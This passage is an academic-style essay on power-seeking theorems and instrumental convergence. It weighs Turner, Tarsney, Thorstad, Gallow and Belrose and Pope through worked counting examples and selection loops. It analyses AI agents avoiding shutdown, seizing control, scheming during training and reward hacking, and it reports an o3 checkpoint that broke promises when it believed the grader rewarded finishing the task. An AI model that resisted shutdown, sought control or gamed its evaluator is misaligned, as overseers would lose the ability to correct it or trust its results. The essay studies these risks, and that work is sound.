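Turner has sketched how the added premise might hold for control over other people. Someone who must work with others can settle fewer matters independently than someone who controls everything. Suppose there are three matters, each with two possible results, giving eight combinations. Without control, an agent decides only the first matter, and other people settle the other two in a known way, so it can bring about two combinations, and the other six require control. Those six contain three copies of the smaller set, so three quarters of the evaluators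 in an orbit with distinct scores favour taking control.

An agent that maximises expected utility has a stronger reason to take control when it does not know what the others will decide. Each option without control is then a lottery over four combinations. The theorem no longer applies, because the eight combinations available with control are all certain outcomes and include no copy of such a lottery. But the best combination is always worth more than an average of several, so the agent prefers control under every evaluator with distinct scores, provided it can take control for certain and without losing utility.

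The possibility of failure can remove the majority. Suppose an agent can accept one outcome for certain or try to take control. If the attempt succeeds, it can choose between two other outcomes. If the attempt fails, people stop the agent, which is a fourth outcome. The utilities 10, 9, 6 and 0 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways:

| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Trying for control is better | Accepting is better |
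|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 14 |

When the attempt always succeeds, the larger set has the two-to-one majority that the theorem guarantees. When half of the attempts fail, each outcome that requires control carries an even chance of being stopped, and most arrangements favour accepting. With other utilities, the larger set can keep its majority at the same odds, so in this environment the sizes of the two sets do not determine which option most arrangements favour.

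The kind of power also matters, because staying switched on is different from taking control away from people. People sometimes want an agent to stay on, and Turner and Tadepalli mention a map-making robot that should prevent its own deactivation. Even if most outcomes in an environment require an agent to keep running, few may require it to overpower anyone.

Omohundro and Bostrom's claim about shared intermediate goals is known as instrumental convergence. Thorstad argues that predictions of human disempowerment need a strong version of this claim, and that none of its leading defences establishes that version. Tarsney takes a more favourable view in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), formalising instrumental convergence and power-seeking in terms of decision theory and finding at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals.

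## From counting evaluators to predicting what gets selected

A selection loop uses one evaluator, and the orbit theorem does not determine which one. To predict what the loop will probably select, we need a probability for each evaluator as well as a count of them.

### When a majority becomes a probability

Suppose a developer chooses among the six Pac-Man reward functions by rolling a die. Four of the six send Pac-Man right, so Pac-Man goes right with probability 2/3. The same reasoning works for any symmetric distribution, meaning one that gives an evaluator and all its relabelled versions the same probability. Within each orbit, the fraction of evaluators that favour B is then the probability of drawing one that does. In every orbit, at least n times as many evaluators favour B as favour A, so an evaluator drawn from a symmetric distribution is at least n times as likely to favour B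 as to favour A.

Tarsney uses this symmetry to define a "randomly generated" goal. The reasoning is that someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to expect it to value one outcome more than another. Tarsney also requires that every region of possible utility functions has some probability, and that agents who value all outcomes equally have none.

Any knowledge about the developer can break the symmetry. For example, if each of the two arrangements that rank the ghost first has probability 0.3 and each of the other four has probability 0.1, Pac-Man runs into the ghost with probability 0.6, even though the count is still four to two in favour of the fruits.

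The proof of the orbit theorem shows how much unevenness a majority can survive, although Turner and Tadepalli do not draw this consequence. Suppose that every evaluator favouring A is at most r times as probable as each of its n relabelled partners. Together, the partners then have at least n/r times its probability. By the third clause of definition 3.5, no two evaluators share a partner, so

$$\Pr(\text{evaluator favours } B) \;\ge\; \frac{n}{r}\,\Pr(\text{evaluator favours } A).$$

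In the weighted example, n is 2 and r is 3, so the odds are at least 2 to 3, which are the odds we found. If n is 100, the majority remains as long as each evaluator favouring A is less than 100 times as probable as each of its partners.

Real developers choose evaluators far less evenly than that. Someone who wants a program to stop when its job is done will almost always write an evaluator that favours stopping, even if stopping is one outcome among a million. This unevenness can also favour the larger set. Hardly anyone would build a Pac-Man agent and reward it for dying, so the probability of going right is much higher than 2/3.

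### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad thinks predictions of catastrophe need a strong form of instrumental convergence, in which a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some intermediate goal so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Finding something useful is a much weaker condition than pursuing it that far. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because the welfare of others and the rule of law also matter.

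One challenge to deriving this strong form from the 2021 theorem is that avoiding shutdown is different from pursuing catastrophic power. If an agent already has goals that would disempower humanity, a tendency to avoid shutdown explains why people might fail to stop it, but not why it would have those goals. A tendency to seek power in the 2021 paper's sense doesn't explain the goals either, since an agent could seek that power to help people, drink green tea or save the whales.

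The best reply is that switching a system off is how people would correct most other mistakes. A slightly wrong goal does limited harm if operators can stop the system, and Thorstad accepts that shutdown avoidance is an important part of the wider argument. But this reply needs a separate reason to expect harmful goals.

Whether one agent's power comes at the expense of others also depends on the situation. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion. Each has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. When agents want different things and will not defer to each other, one can be sure of its preferred outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power in such cases would mean disempowering others.

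The same gap exists for selection loops. In the earlier server example, four fifths of the evaluators selected a plan that involved requesting administrator rights, but those rights fall far short of control over the company.

Thorstad's second challenge is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available outside it, and by the 2021 theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

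For example, suppose an agent that maximises average reward can settle in a shutdown state or in any of five other states. If the rewards are distinct, five sixths of the ways to assign them to the states favour one of the other five. If we replace the shutdown state with 20 Dreamland states, 20 of the 25 states where the agent can settle are in Dreamland, so four fifths of the assignments favour going there.

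Thorstad sees two possible responses, each with a problem. Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers can remove the threat by building one. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike and value them similarly, but then we can no longer predict how the agent will treat shutdown by counting states.

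Thorstad does not consider one way of developing the second response. If the agent gives all of Dreamland a single value, Dreamland counts as one outcome, just as the shutdown state did. If it still values the other five states separately, five sixths of the arrangements again favour those. This is the same move as counting over item weights instead of screens in Montezuma's Revenge. The theorem still applies, but only after someone has worked out by other means which outcomes the agent distinguishes.

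Counting raw states would give absurd results. A world with 100 undecided yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, and 100 bits of computer memory have as many possible states. If every bit pattern had its own value, that memory would offer an agent as many outcomes as the world does.

A developer could pad the menu of a selection loop in the same way. Suppose we add 3,000 harmless programs that do nothing to the earlier menu of 3 programs in A and 300 in B. Over an orbit with distinct scores, a harmless program would come first about 91% of the time. But if the developer's evaluator tests whether programs sort a list correctly, all the additions fail, and the loop's choice does not change even though the count has reversed.

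Thorstad's remaining challenge is that we learn little about what an agent will do from what it would do with permuted values. In an environment from the 2021 paper, an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. It values the eight states, beginning with shutdown, at (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), so it shuts down. Swapping the 3 with the last value gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and the agent would then go to the right-hand room. Most such swaps would lead it away from shutdown, but they don't change what it does with its actual values.

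The swaps would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the other values. Thorstad's counterexample is a person who can help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person was lucky not to become one. If blackmail and murder are added as options, with values of −150 and −500, then 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of the values rank a crime highest. The added options raise the share of arrangements that favor crime from half to three quarters without making the person any more likely to commit one.

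In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad separates two readings of "most". If the word describes how a given agent behaves, the permutations are irrelevant. If it describes the agents designers might have produced, someone has to show that designers could easily have arrived at a permuted reward function.

The strongest reply is that training does not cover every situation. A person's upbringing covers robbery, but in Krakovna and Kramar's model, training does not settle the rewards around shutdown. Thorstad expects capable models to generalise sensibly anyway, because they learn from vast amounts of text and understand moral reasons. In a scenario from Stuart Russell, a system is told to cure cancer quickly, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it said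 no and gave the right moral reasons.

That exchange is weak evidence about behaviour, because a model can state the right reasons and still act against them when rewarded for it. For example, the late o3 checkpoint in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues usually broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. But Thorstad's objection to the count still holds, because the count gives no reason to expect such behaviour.

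### Power that almost every goal favours

Tarsney defends part of the instrumental convergence claim without relying on a majority of goals. In Tarsney's framework, an agent moves through a finite decision tree with choices and chance events, and maximises expected utility over the final outcomes. A position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from, and a larger set means more power. "Larger" can be defined in several ways, which support claims of different strength.

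The strongest claim applies when every lottery available in one position lies strictly inside the set available in the other. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the first position, the agent can only get each with probability 1/3. In the second, it can choose one outcome to get with probability 1/2, and it gets each of the others with probability 1/4. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, the first position is worth 5 and the second 6.25. The second position is better for any utilities that are not all equal.

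Since this holds for all of these agents, it does not matter how probable each utility function is, whereas at the Pac-Man fork, weighting the utility functions by probability undermined the counting argument.

Real choices rarely expand an agent's options in every direction. If we only require that the larger set contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, as in the orbit theorems, the larger set may have no advantage. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which is a relabelled copy of the up lottery, and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), which is an additional option. An agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it has the opposite preference. The additional option therefore appeals only to agents that would go down anyway, and a random agent is equally likely to go up or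 down.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes and two positions. The first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get the other three with equal probability. The second lets it give any one outcome probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/6.

| Utilities of the four outcomes | Rule out one | Raise one | Better position |
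|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 | Rule out one |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Raise one |

An agent that likes most outcomes wants protection against the bad one, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. Rearranging the utilities within a row does not turn one kind of agent into the other. Symmetry makes the members of an orbit equally likely, but it does not determine how likely each orbit is. To predict the choice, we need to know which kind of agent is more common.

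This problem disappears for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be worth more to any expected-utility maximiser. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change their value only slightly. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Instrumental convergence may predict little if future agents face many competing powers and seeking control is risky and has serious downsides.

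Tarsney leaves the calculation for agents with a limited chance of success to later work, but a simple version shows how the decision to seek control depends on an agent's ordinary prospects. Suppose control is worth 1 to the agent, a failed attempt 0, and its ordinary prospects v. The agent attempts to gain control if its chance of success is greater than v. That chance must be above 90% if v is 0.9, but only above 20% if v is 0.2.

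Tarsney does not discuss selection loops, but the argument about near-absolute power implies that choosing a loop's evaluator carefully offers less protection than the argument about majorities suggests. If a loop compares policies by their results in the world, a policy that gains near-absolute power and uses it to produce the highest-scoring result will beat its rivals under almost any evaluator.

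The loop would have to include such a policy among its candidates, and ordinary candidates would have to score well below the maximum. If the evaluator is a pass/fail test that an honest program already passes, gaining control cannot raise the score. The programs then tie, and the choice between them depends on the generator. An evaluator that penalises how a policy reached its result would also remove the advantage.

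### More likely is not the same as likely

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts from ignorance about an agent's desires, as Tarsney does, but reaches more sceptical conclusions. Gallow's imaginary superintelligence, Sia, desires each way the world could go with a randomly drawn strength. These strengths are independent and have the same expected value, and strengths above and below that value are equally likely. Sia can also care about how a result comes about. If Sia would rather spend time calculating digits of π than taking over the world, a model that leaves out this preference overstates the appeal of taking over.

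For any two actions in a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With more than two, Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, provided the desires follow the same normal distribution. Suppose one action guarantees an outcome, two others each lead to a coin flip between two outcomes, and no two actions share an outcome. Sia then chooses the guaranteed outcome about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32% of the time. The value of a coin flip is the average of two random values, which varies less than a single value and so is less likely to be the highest.

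In a decision with n actions, Sia chooses each action with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This lower bound is 25% for three actions and 12.5% for four.

Gallow finds two more biases in sequences of decisions: Sia tends to preserve its present desires and to make choices that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers ten different prizes, one a day, and ends when Sia takes one. One plan takes the first prize and nine wait for a later one, so Sia waits on the first day with probability 90%. This agrees with the orbit theorem, since waiting leads to nine copies of taking the first prize. It is also consistent with the result about pairs of actions, because the ten plans are equally likely.

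But preferring more choices is different from preferring to stay alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. Most plans begin with Russian roulette, so, other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Getting rid of humanity might also reduce the number of choices Sia faces, because other agents force decisions on it.

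The bias towards preserving desires is also in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow warns that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Gallow does not discuss selection loops, but the warning applies to them too. In the menu with 3 programs in A and 300 in B, most evaluators select from B, but only 1 in 303 selects any particular program. If 10 of the programs in B give themselves extra permissions, about 3% of evaluators select one of those 10. The majority for B therefore helps us predict only the properties that all programs in B share.

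When readers of a draft objected to the random desires, Gallow replied that this was the most natural distribution available and asked them for a better one. That is hard to provide for a future superintelligence but much easier for a selection loop, because a developer can list the evaluators under consideration and score the same pool of candidates with each, as in the BiasReducer experiment. If four of five evaluators pick a program with extra permissions, that is a better basis for prediction than a count over millions of evaluators that nobody would use.

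### The dispute over counting arguments

A wider dispute over the step from "more numerous" to "more likely" began in 2024, when Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* on the AI Optimists blog. They were responding to Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, where an AI system behaves well in training to gain power later. According to the argument they criticised, a schemer could have almost any final goal, whereas a system that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. On this view there are "more" schemers, so we should expect training to produce one unless something prevents it.

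Belrose and Pope replied with a parody. Suppose a neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the examples is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}.$$

Almost all of them give wrong answers to new problems. If training picked one of them at random, the network would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 attempts. But networks trained on this task do learn to solve addition problems that were not in their training data.

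Belrose and Pope cite Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to classify their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. These networks often had parameters close to those of networks that generalised well, yet ordinary training did not produce them. Belrose and Pope conclude that training does not sample evenly from the functions that fit the data. They reject the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any, and estimate the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

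In the comments, several readers said that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. A simple function corresponds to more settings of a network's weights than a complicated one, so counting settings instead of functions could predict that networks generalise. Another commenter asked what counting adds if simplicity determines which possibilities are likely. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its bias is close to 60%, even though almost every guess about the bias is wrong. The reply was that one can always multiply each count by a relative probability, in which case both sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about the probabilities.

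Carlsmith accepted that the same reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting before there was evidence about it, but did not think this unreasonable. Carlsmith argued that knowing networks generalise does not by itself justify a low probability of scheming if we still know little about what training favours. The parody therefore refutes a uniform count over functions but does not settle how probable scheming is.

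The orbit theorems concern only numbers of parameters, so they don't commit anyone to a uniform count. The parody applies to anyone who reads those numbers as probabilities. It also shows that a larger majority is not a safer basis for prediction, because an astronomically large one gave the wrong answer for addition.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand to explain why the choice of count matters. Suppose an equilateral triangle is inscribed in a circle, and we draw a random chord, which is a line segment joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until we say how we draw the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose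 the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

The 15 written plans from the earlier example raise the same problem, because the majority reversed when the evaluator scored the plans' consequences instead of their wording.

One commenter on the 2026 post objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of counting them. The post's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. The author agreed that counts provide some evidence, but thought they provide less the further they are from how people train AI systems.

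### Evaluators chosen on purpose, with accidental errors

Thorstad (2024) objects to the theorems' "designer neutrality". They assume almost nothing about the people who build a system, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. The objection is stronger for selection loops than for trained agents, because a loop applies the evaluator its developer supplies, whereas an agent can learn a goal that differs from its training reward.

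A developer's evaluator can still be wrong in ways that nobody chose. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that was rewarded for leaving as few tomatoes as possible visibly dry and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's top when released. It learned to stand the red block on end and let it fall.

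Belrose and Pope describe a similar failure in an imaginary hospital that uses best-of-N. A language model writes N plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. When N is very large, they expect the winner to be something like a plan to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They do not expect blackmail or hacking, because the classifier learned from past medical plans, in which such features were not signs of a safe plan.

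Errors like these are usually not relabellings of the intended evaluator. If watering the tomatoes deserves 1, and wearing the bucket and doing nothing deserve 0, the intended scores are (1, 0, 0). The flawed evaluator gives (1, 1, 0), which is in a different orbit, so the orbit theorem does not directly cover such mistakes. The number of candidates can still matter if mistakes are equally likely to fall on any of them.

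None of the works discussed here models this, but a small calculation can illustrate it. Suppose a developer intends every good program to score above every harmful one, but by mistake each harmful program independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above all the good ones. The loop compares every program and returns the highest-scoring one.

Now suppose the developer revises the evaluator by trial. Whenever the winner looks harmful, the developer lowers its score and runs the loop again, stopping when a winner looks acceptable. Suppose also that the developer would fail to recognise one in ten of the harmful programs, and that no revision introduces a new error.

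| Harmful programs on the menu | Chance of a harmful winner without revision | Chance after revision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |

The developer's intentions are the same in every row, but the chance of selecting a harmful program grows with the number of harmful programs. This restores part of the counting argument, except that we now count places where the evaluator might be wrong instead of counting all evaluators. Revision reduces the risk as much as removing nine tenths of the harmful programs would. The developer's judgement acts as a second evaluator, and the programs that remain dangerous are those that pass both.

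The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. An evaluator that judges programs by a few features makes the same mistake about many programs at once. If the 3,000 harmful programs fall into three groups, the evaluator treats programs within each group alike, and each group has a 1-in-1,000 chance of scoring too high, then the chance of a harmful winner without revision is 0.3% instead of 95%. We would then need to count the ways the evaluator can fail, and there may be few of these even if there are many programs.

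The chance of selecting a harmful program also depends on the generator. If 2% of the programs it produces are harmful, a sample of 64 contains about one, and that chance is roughly 0.1%. With a sample of 256, it is about 0.5%.

A harmful winner need not involve power. The hospital plan that avoids all surgery scores well because of an error, and it gives nobody control over anything. The revised count would predict power-seeking only if most of the candidates that an evaluator might overrate gained control or resisted shutdown. Whether they do depends on the task and on what the generator tends to propose. The condition would fail in the menu where only 10 of the 300 programs in B gave themselves extra permissions.
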